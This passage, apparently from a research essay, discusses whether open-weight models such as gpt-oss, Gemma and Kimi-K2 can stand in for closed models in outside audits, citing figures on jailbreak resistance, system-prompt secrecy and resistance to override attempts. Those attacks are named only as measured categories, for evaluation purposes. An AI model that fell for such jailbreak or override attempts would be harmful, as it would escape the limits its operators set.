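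Requests can change what a company measures, but the company still chooses which ones to carry out. It might also be slow to publish an unflattering result. Agreeing on the analysis and on publication before anyone sees the results would reduce this problem.

Outsiders would also have to trust that the numbers came from the right model and the right input. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes reported a classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance at detecting this, however many queries they made (AUROC about 0.50). Seeing the score before it was rounded to yes or no raised AUROC by 0.08 on average. The last hidden layer added another 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05. These were tiny classifiers, but the same reasoning applies here, because a company can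 more easily fake one number than several that must be consistent. Returning some log-probabilities with a result would make it easier to check.

### Open models from the makers of closed ones

Some companies that sell closed models also publish open-weight ones. Google has Gemma, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. The gpt-oss models seem a natural stand-in for a closed GPT model, and OpenAI's model card gives some reasons to use them that way. Their tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, so ordinary text should split into mostly the same tokens, which makes token-by-token comparison easier. OpenAI trained the models to reason with techniques similar to those used for o3 and describes their personality as similar to that of the models in ChatGPT. The larger one fits on a single 80 GB GPU.

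The card also compares them with o4-mini, a closed reasoning model:

| Measure | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to jailbreaks about non-violent crime | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Safe replies in hard conversations about threats and harassment | 83.2% | 69.5% |
| Keeps the system prompt secret | 83.2% | 99.3% |
| Resists a user's attempt to override the system prompt | 78.0% | 91.7% |
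| Wrong answers to questions about people | 49.1% | 36.1% |

Using gpt-oss-120b as a stand-in would have given a roughly accurate estimate of how well o4-mini resists known jailbreaks, but would have made o4-mini look much weaker than it was against attempts to override the system prompt. Even if the two models' averages are equal, they may fail on different prompts, so equal averages aren't enough to justify using one model to explain a particular failure of the other.

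More direct tests suggest that a shared developer helps only a little. In Chlenski and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o's log-odds agreed slightly better with those of Llama 3.3-70B ($r^2$ = 0.852) than with those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (0.838). Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, they estimated that a shared developer raised this chance by 2.2 percentage points, while it rose by about 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A capable model from another company may therefore be a better stand-in than a weak one from the same company.

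Tool use shows a similar pattern. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on customer-service tasks. One of its scores counted only optional steps, such as looking up a reservation again before cancelling it, to measure habits rather than competence. Pairs of models from the same family scored 5.9 points higher on overall similarity of tool use than pairs from different families. But Moonshot's open-weight Kimi-K2, with reasoning on, scored 82.7% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost the same as Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 (83.0%). Kimi-K2's wording was less similar to Sonnet 4.5's than Opus 4.1's was.

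Yang and colleagues suspect that such similarity comes from distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output. In a controlled experiment, distillation moved a model's tool use towards its teacher's and away from an unrelated model's. This suggests that what a model was trained on may matter more than who made it, though it doesn't prove that Moonshot trained Kimi-K2 on Claude.

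Gemma, Google's open-weight family, resembled a closed model in a study of internals but differed from closed models in a study of social behaviour. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) looks in Gemma for a structure that Sofroniew and colleagues had found in Claude. The two main dimensions along which emotions differ accounted for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variation in Gemma, compared with about 27% and 14% in Claude, although some correlations were weaker. Evidently the structure can be similar in models from different companies. In *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025), Gemma 3 was the outlier when models chose leaders for groups. Seeing cues about people's identities changed the closed models' choices but not Gemma's.

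The most important comparison is between an open model and a closed one from the same company, but none of these studies singles it out. Gemma and Gemini 2.5 would be the easiest pair to test, because existing users can apparently still get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5.

An open model made to resemble a closed one might be a better stand-in. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring companies to release a small "analog" of each frontier model within three months of its launch. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters and would be trained on the same data with the same objectives, then trained further on the large model's output. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000.

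That figure is almost certainly too low. It is based on 5,700 GPU-hours of training from scratch, while gpt-oss-20b took a little over 200,000. At the hourly price Upadhyay and colleagues assume, that much training would cost about $2.5 million, which a frontier company could still easily afford.

Their evidence for transfer is also weaker than they suggest. In their main examples, researchers transferred steering directions from small open models to others with at most 8 billion parameters, using a translation fitted to both models. Only the company could fit that translation for a closed model. But if it did so and reported how well the translation worked, an analog would be one of the few stand-ins released with validation.

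Companies can also release a closed model's weights once it has lost its commercial value. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes a similar release in 2019, when OpenAI, for a different reason, published a smaller version of GPT-2 first and the full version later. The small version was the natural stand-in for the full one until anyone could compare the two. Such a release comes too late for research on the current frontier, but researchers can use it to check how well earlier stand-ins worked. With GPT-4's weights, for example, they could find out how much worse Llama 2's confidence scores were than GPT-4's.
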